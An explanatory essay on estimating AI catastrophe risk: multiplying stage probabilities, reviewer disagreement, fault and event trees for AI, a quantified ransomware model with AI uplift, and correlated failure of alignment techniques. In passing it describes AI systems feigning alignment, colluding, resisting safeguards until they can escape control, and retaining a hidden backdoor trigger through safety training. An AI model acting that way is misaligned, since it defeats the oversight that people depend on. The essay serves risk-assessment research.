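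Suppose ten companies each build a very powerful AI system, each has a 95 percent chance of keeping control of it, and a catastrophe follows if any one of them fails. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten keep control is about 60 percent. If they all rely on the same safety method, which works for everyone or for no one, that chance is 95 percent. A shared design is a weakness in a reactor with two pumps, where either alone would be enough, because one flaw can disable both. Here every company has to succeed, so a shared method reduces ten separate chances of failure to one.

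Researchers disagree about how the conditions for an AI catastrophe combine. A forum entry, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, contrasts Carlsmith, who thinks all six of his conditions must hold, with the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several is enough. It adds that both views are simplifications, since a catastrophe might require A and B together, or C alone. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one. Avoiding catastrophe until 2070 does not achieve that state if the danger continues afterward.

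*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes discussions whose participants agreed that Carlsmith's structure leans toward optimism. They did not think switching to a model in which survival needs many separate successes would fix this, since that model leans toward pessimism. They seem right. In principle the choice should not matter, because "all six must go wrong for disaster" means the same as "any one going right is enough for safety". Soares and Carlsmith get different answers because they disagree about what would be enough to save us, and no rule about multiplying probabilities can resolve that disagreement.

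Some of the dependence between stages may even be negative. An AI failure that does a trillion dollars of damage, for example, could lead governments to act before anything worse happens. Carlsmith expects failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and cites the reaction against nuclear power after its accidents as a precedent. This is partly why Carlsmith gives a probability of only 40 percent to the step from trillion-dollar damage to a complete loss of human power.

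Reactions to a failure could also backfire. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) describes a case in which an early disaster leads to a ban, research loses its funding, and a powerful AI arrives anyway when methods of control are out of date. Grossi suggests that the reaction to nuclear accidents similarly held back safer reactor designs. Existing plants, however, seem to have become safer, since the estimated accident rate at American reactors fell steeply after Three Mile Island. But regulators had decades to improve reactors one at a time, and they may have much less time with AI.

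### What disagreement among reviewers can show

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and most gave their own probability for each premise. Their overall estimates ranged from about one in 5 million to more than 77 percent. Among those who answered all six premises, estimates for the step from large-scale damage to a complete loss of human power ranged from 0.5 percent to 95 percent. Carlsmith had predicted that critics would mostly dispute the stage probabilities rather than the method, and these answers support that prediction.

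An online analysis of the answers found that 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time. But the correlations come from the same handful of people and are not independent. Soares had also given one figure for several premises together, and the analysis split it evenly among them, which by itself makes the answers look more alike.

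The correlation between reviewers' estimates for different stages reflects disagreement between the reviewers, and is not evidence that the stages themselves are correlated. Suppose one person gives a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow in both Oslo and Lima, and another gives 30 percent for both. Their answers are perfectly correlated, even though rain in Oslo has nothing to do with rain in Lima. If everyone instead gave 60 percent for each of two neighboring villages, their answers would show no correlation, even though rain in one village nearly guarantees rain in the other. The reviewers were also estimating conditional probabilities, so their figures should already have included any dependence they believed in.

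The pattern does matter to a reader who cannot tell which reviewer to trust. Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Averaging their answers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent, while multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11 percent. A reader who thinks each reviewer equally likely to be right should use the 11 percent, because either the pessimists or the optimists are right about the whole chain. Shared uncertainty therefore doubles the estimate, a much smaller effect than in the 90-or-30 example. The doubling also depends heavily on two of the nine reviewers, whose products make up nearly three-quarters of the sum of all nine.

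A survey of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, at first looks like better evidence for Yudkowsky's charge. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports their combined figures from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
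| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median overall estimate is about five times the product of their median stage estimates. Multiplication may have given too low an answer, but the gap may also be an accident of how their answers were combined, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. For the nine reviewers above, the difference is in the opposite direction, since their medians multiply to 9.6 percent while the median of their individual products is 3.5 percent. Testing whether multiplication gives too low an answer would require comparing each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. In one such case, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the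 original reviewers, gave six figures that multiply to 44 percent but an overall estimate of 65 percent.

The difference between medians and means also explains most of another surprising result. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied a range of uncertainty to the inputs of a model like Carlsmith's and got a best estimate of 1.6 percent, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Bates argues that means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. But if the inputs vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so spreading them out around the same means cannot reduce the expected risk. The spread only makes the typical value lower than the average, as with the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt figure, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average.

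### Missing safeguards and second routes

Other authors have built chains with different stages. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive. AI may never become extremely powerful for technical reasons, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail:

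P(doom) = P(no technical barrier) × P(no ban) × P(no alignment) × P(no oversight)

where each factor is conditional on the failures before it. With 50 percent for each, the result is 6.25 percent.

Grossi, responding to an earlier version of the paper, accepts the formula but not the last 50 percent. Other AI systems may be the best tool for watching powerful AI systems, but they can't be used that way if nobody has learned to align AI. If half of the ways to make oversight work depend on aligned AI, the chance that oversight fails rises from 50 to 75 percent and the total from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. If a third of the ways depend on alignment and another third on a successful ban, the total is 10.4 percent. The halves and thirds are arbitrary, and Grossi acknowledges that treating unknown options as equally likely is controversial. The example still shows how easily someone can write "conditional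 on the previous layers failing" and then enter an unconditional number. The same mistake is possible with Surry's backup feedwater pumps, which were less reliable once grid power had failed.

Leaving a survival story out of this model can make it overestimate the risk, the opposite of what happens when a fault tree leaves out an accident path. Dung raises this problem in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, where he says the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might coexist, a future that does not always fit any of the four stories. Grossi calculates that one further safeguard with a 50 percent chance of success would halve the total to 3.1 percent, and four would reduce it to 0.4 percent. Since nobody knows how many safeguards are missing, Grossi doubts that any number or even range for the total makes sense. That goes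 a little far, because a proposed safeguard has to be a real possibility before it is assigned a 50 percent chance. Reactor analysts had a milder version of the missing-safeguard problem when they gave operators little credit for improvising.

Growiec and Prettner's model, most recently revised in April 2026, has two routes to disaster. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the probability that AI able to replace all human labor arrives, p<sub>2</sub> that it takes over the main decisions, and p<sub>3</sub> that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start. Even if they are aligned at first, they may later go wrong in a way that the system will not let anyone correct, with probability p<sub>4</sub>. Then

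p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, early misalignment contributes 12.5 percent and late misalignment 6.25 percent, for a total of 19 percent. In another of their examples, with values of 100, 30, 30 and 50 percent, late misalignment contributes more than half of the 20 percent total. Counting only AI that is misaligned from the start would give 9 percent. Neglecting a route in this way is one of the errors on Yudkowsky's list, and any fault tree can correct it with an OR gate.

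Growiec and Prettner chose these illustrative numbers to match totals that well-known people had given publicly, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 50 percent, and they warn readers not to attribute the stage values to those people. The calculation starts from an overall opinion and finds stages consistent with it, so it gives no independent support for any of the totals. Some people who start with separate stages may also adjust them until the product feels right, which would make the method's precision misleading.

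Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give a probability. They borrow the engineering term "failure-mode analysis" but reject a single multiplication of capability, autonomy, access and similar factors, because different pathways need different conditions. For instance, people can do severe harm by misusing a system with little autonomy. They distinguish institutions' capacity to prevent a catastrophe from the capacity to recover from one, but note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. This is the kind of shared cause engineers look for, and multiplying the two failure probabilities as if they were independent would understate the danger.

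### Where the engineering parallel stops

None of these works tests chained AI estimates against the record of reactor or Shuttle estimates. Grossi comes closest, citing the accident researchers James Reason and Nancy Leveson to argue that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of its individual layers. Inferring anything about AI from the engineering record is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy is weak in several places.

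First, the vendors who estimated shutdown failures largely treated redundant parts as independent, while Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. explicitly ask for the probability of each stage given the earlier ones. They may still misjudge these probabilities, but because they have already tried to include dependence, correcting their product with something like a beta factor would count it twice.

The probabilities assigned to the stages are also much larger than those for engineered safeguards, which limits how far the total can be underestimated. If all of Carlsmith's premises were certain, the total would rise from 5 percent to 100 percent, a factor of about 20. For two safeguards that are each estimated to fail once in 1,000 demands, the same change would raise the total by a factor of a million. A calculation like Carlsmith's therefore cannot be too low by as much as the worst engineering estimates.

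That protection disappears for people who give very low probabilities, so the engineering experience is much more relevant to them. The reviewer with the lowest total gave the premise about alignment 0.1 percent and the one about humanity losing power 0.5 percent, and reached about one in 5 million. If there is even a 1 percent chance that this reasoning is wrong and Carlsmith's 5 percent is right, the risk is at least 1 in 2,000, more than 2,000 times the reviewer's figure. The same argument applies to anyone who puts the chance of survival at one in a million.

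Estimates of AI risk have no failure records like those for pumps and valves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI rely on theoretical arguments and expert judgment about events that have never happened, with no standard method for producing them. Growiec and Prettner find no close analogies either. Nobody will be able to count existential catastrophes the way engineers could eventually count core melts and lost Shuttles. Carlsmith's last premise, that a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe, is largely an ethical claim rather than a forecast in the usual sense. The superforecasters gave it 40 percent and Carlsmith gave it 95 percent, and the gap is mostly a disagreement about values.

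Unlike a pump, an AI system might also work against its safeguards. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A system that wanted to escape control would look for the weakest safeguard and might behave well until it could get past all of them. The closest parallel in the Reactor Safety Study is sabotage, which Rasmussen's team left out of its total.

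For these reasons, the historical multipliers for reactors and launch vehicles cannot be applied directly to AI. They compare a calculated failure rate with a record of failures, and they apply to small risks. Multiplying Carlsmith's 5 percent by five, the correction for a new launch vehicle built under time pressure, gives 25 percent, but multiplying Lifland's 30 percent estimate of the same risk by five gives 150 percent, and a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

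## Fault trees and event trees built for AI systems

Fault trees and event trees can be applied to AI, although the historical multipliers for reactors and rockets may not carry over. Several groups have adapted these methods to AI systems, and some have begun to put numbers in them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the path from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives each path a likelihood and a severity. It argues that most work on AI does one without the other. Companies measure what a model can do in tests, but a test score is not a probability of harm, and a scenario without numbers is little help in deciding which danger to tackle first.

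For scenarios, they adapt fault trees, event trees and related methods, including one for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. For estimates, they recommend structured expert judgment, Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it.

Touzet and colleagues also describe how nuclear power and aviation combine such estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the failure is. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff. Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI, and argue that the probability of some very severe harms must be zero. This is stricter than the aviation rule, which makes one failure survivable without making a crash impossible. They concede that AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees.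 Developers train a model instead of designing it part by part, so nobody can write a complete list of the accidents it should withstand.

Their history of nuclear PRA is more favorable than the record supports. They describe Three Mile Island as the kind of accident that probabilistic methods were well suited to model, but the Reactor Safety Study had left out the poor instrumentation that contributed to the meltdown.

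### Trees with few numbers or none

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) is an early example for AI. It uses fault trees to show which combinations of events and conditions could lead to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Barrett and Baum neither assigned probabilities nor asked experts for them, but saw the model as a foundation for later calculation. Because the tree has no probabilities, it cannot produce a total that is too low. It can show a shared cause, because the same event appears in several branches. But it covers only the pathways Barrett and Baum considered major, so it can still be incomplete.

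Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why component failure rates are of little use for AI systems. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network does not divide as neatly into components. Retraining can also change the network's behavior, and it may fail in a way that nobody included in the tree.

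They therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Touzet and colleagues give their formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given the capability) × P(harm given misuse)

The conditions are in the right places, but if each factor has a tenfold range of uncertainty, the product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The formula also has no term for harm without misuse, such as harm from systems that do their job badly, although the framework is meant to identify such hazards.

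The framework's main strength is its search for missing paths. Assessors examine how a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access could each lead to harm, and they also work backward from possible harms. For unforeseen dangers, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer", which resembles NASA's proposed safety margin. Their list of ways a hazard can spread includes correlation between risks, so the analysis at least includes shared causes. Standard scales and reference examples should make assessors' judgments more consistent, but as in the European feedwater exercise, agreement between assessors does not show that their judgments are accurate.

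### One ransomware attack, step by step

Cybercrime is a better subject for numbers because attacks are common. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. In one, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees. They copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The starting event is an attempt to exploit a known software flaw in a system connected to the internet. Without AI, the expected harm is

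10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The number of gangs is itself the product of several estimates. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 criminal groups and individuals, known as affiliates, carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They based this largely on LockBit, an operation that had about 190 affiliates. They then assumed that roughly 200 of the 700 were gangs of the right size and that 40 percent of those attacked companies of this size. Of the remaining gangs, they assumed that 40 percent both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of those got in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten. The last two percentages come from reports on ransomware in general, so multiplying them assumes that a gang's choice of extortion method is unrelated to how it breaks in. The reported share of cases involving data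 theft also varies from 30 to 96 percent. Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

They settled on 200 attempts per gang after making three rough estimates. They got 150 from the gang's working time, 400 from its need for regular income, and 350 from past successes. The estimate of 350 assumes three or four successes per person per year, but some of the records behind it count successes per affiliate, which can mean one person or a whole gang. If an affiliate is a whole gang, the same calculation gives 35 attempts.

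The chance of success is the product of nine steps:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in through the software flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find important files and backups | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather the data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

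These are judgments loosely based on surveys of company defenses. For the last step, for example, the researchers considered reports that 58 percent of backups fail during recovery. One cybersecurity expert reviewed the model.

Most of the cost per attack is the $650,000 for recovery, a figure from a survey that included companies of about this size. The other $165,000 is the expected ransom, assuming 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000.

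Murray and colleagues could compare part of the result with recorded data. If all affiliates earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with recorded payments of $813 million in 2024. Few estimates of AI risk can be checked this way. However, the comparison tests only the ransoms and only the calculation without AI. It could also miss errors that offset each other, such as overestimating the number of gangs and underestimating the number of attempts.

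### Adding AI to the attack

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve a particular cybersecurity test problem. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had defended this reliance on experts by pointing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses them to estimate reactor risks. For AI at the level of October 2025, the ransomware model's most likely result is $103 million a year, with a 90 percent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. (The earlier $102 million is a simple product, not the result of a simulation, so comparing the two does not show the effect of AI.)

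Nine human experts gave estimates for this model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges. Some did and others hardly did at all. Even a perfect score on this check would not have shown that the group was right, and nobody tested the experts on questions with known answers, which Cooke had done with space experts.

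For the other eight models, and for the dollar figures above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for the experts by playing five characters, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and in some cases its estimate of the increase in total risk was less than a tenth of the humans' figure. The five characters also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because characters played by one language model can share its mistakes.

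In two of the nine models, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the mean. The second reason is the error described earlier for overconfident experts, and here it helped reverse a result.

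The model allows for dependence between steps. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so one pessimist's estimates are used together. But a company that has failed to stop eight steps probably has weak defenses, and an expert has to account for this when estimating the ninth. Suppose each step succeeds 90 percent of the time at half of companies and 57 percent at the rest. Multiplying the nine averages gives a 6 percent chance that all nine steps succeed, but the correct figure is 20 percent.

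The models exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimated risk. This model also lowers it by counting a gang that steals data but fails to encrypt anything as having failed, although the victim still has costs. Murray and colleagues raise the estimate by assuming that attackers can get around all of an AI system's safeguards and by leaving out defenders' own use of AI. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

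### Alignment techniques that may fail together

A ransomware attack succeeds only if the gang gets through every step. AI developers hope to make catastrophe similarly difficult for a dangerous AI system by combining safety techniques so that all of them would have to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this approach depends on the techniques failing independently. If ten techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and one in 10 if they always fail together.

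They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, using seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
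- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
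| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

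The counts come from Dung and Mai's summary table. Their text is less favorable to the last two techniques. They write that iterated amplification may also be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and that extreme capabilities could defeat Scientist AI.

The three techniques at the top are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they also share the most failure conditions. Every condition that may cause human feedback to fail may also cause the other two to fail. Six of the seven techniques may fail if good behavior does not carry over to new situations. Debate and representation engineering share only that condition, so they are better to combine, but when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had shown that debate could be built into a leading AI system. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but they lower performance or require a great deal of human work.

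Sharing a condition does not mean that techniques always fail together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems learn to deceive their trainers, and that each of three techniques then has a 50 percent chance of failing. If they never fail otherwise, each has a 5 percent chance of failure overall. Multiplying these gives one chance in 8,000 that all three fail, but the correct figure is

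0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or one in 80. Three layers are still four times safer than one, just not 400 times safer. Anyone who counts safeguards as layers should therefore start with a condition such as deception and ask which techniques would survive it, as Lewis and colleagues recommended for fires and floods at reactors.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The entries are their own judgments, and "may fail" can mean a small chance or a large one. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might work under different conditions. One experiment they cite supports their concern. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against deliberate attacks together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behavior from a language model.

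### Whether to use the numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The ransomware model supports this, since nobody could have spotted the ambiguity about affiliates in a report that only called the risk "high". Some comparisons also hold even when the total is wrong. Because the factors multiply, a defense that halves the gang's chance of spreading to other machines halves the expected harm, whether there is one gang or 40. Rankings based on the experts' estimates are less reliable. Across the nine models, the researchers found no consistent pattern in which steps of an attack AI helped most.

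Touzet and colleagues acknowledge the opposite worry, that people give too much weight to a number because it looks precise. They describe a US Navy submarine safety program that does not accept PRA results for certification, because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence from observations, measurements or tests. None of the AI totals would meet that standard. They could still be useful for comparing designs, as PRA was for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after 1979, as long as the comparison does not depend on the models' weakest inputs.

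The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments but leave most of the method open, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models who sign the EU's more specific code of practice agree to model and estimate large-scale risks using "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. Murray and colleagues (2025) describe companies' own safety frameworks as typically requiring safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, without estimating the probability of harm.

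Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers would estimate the risk, independent experts would audit the estimate, and regulators would compare it with a fixed limit. The limit would give developers a reason to choose inputs that lower the estimate, as NASA did when it chose its booster failure rate. Auditors would therefore need to see the inputs and their sources as well as the final estimate.
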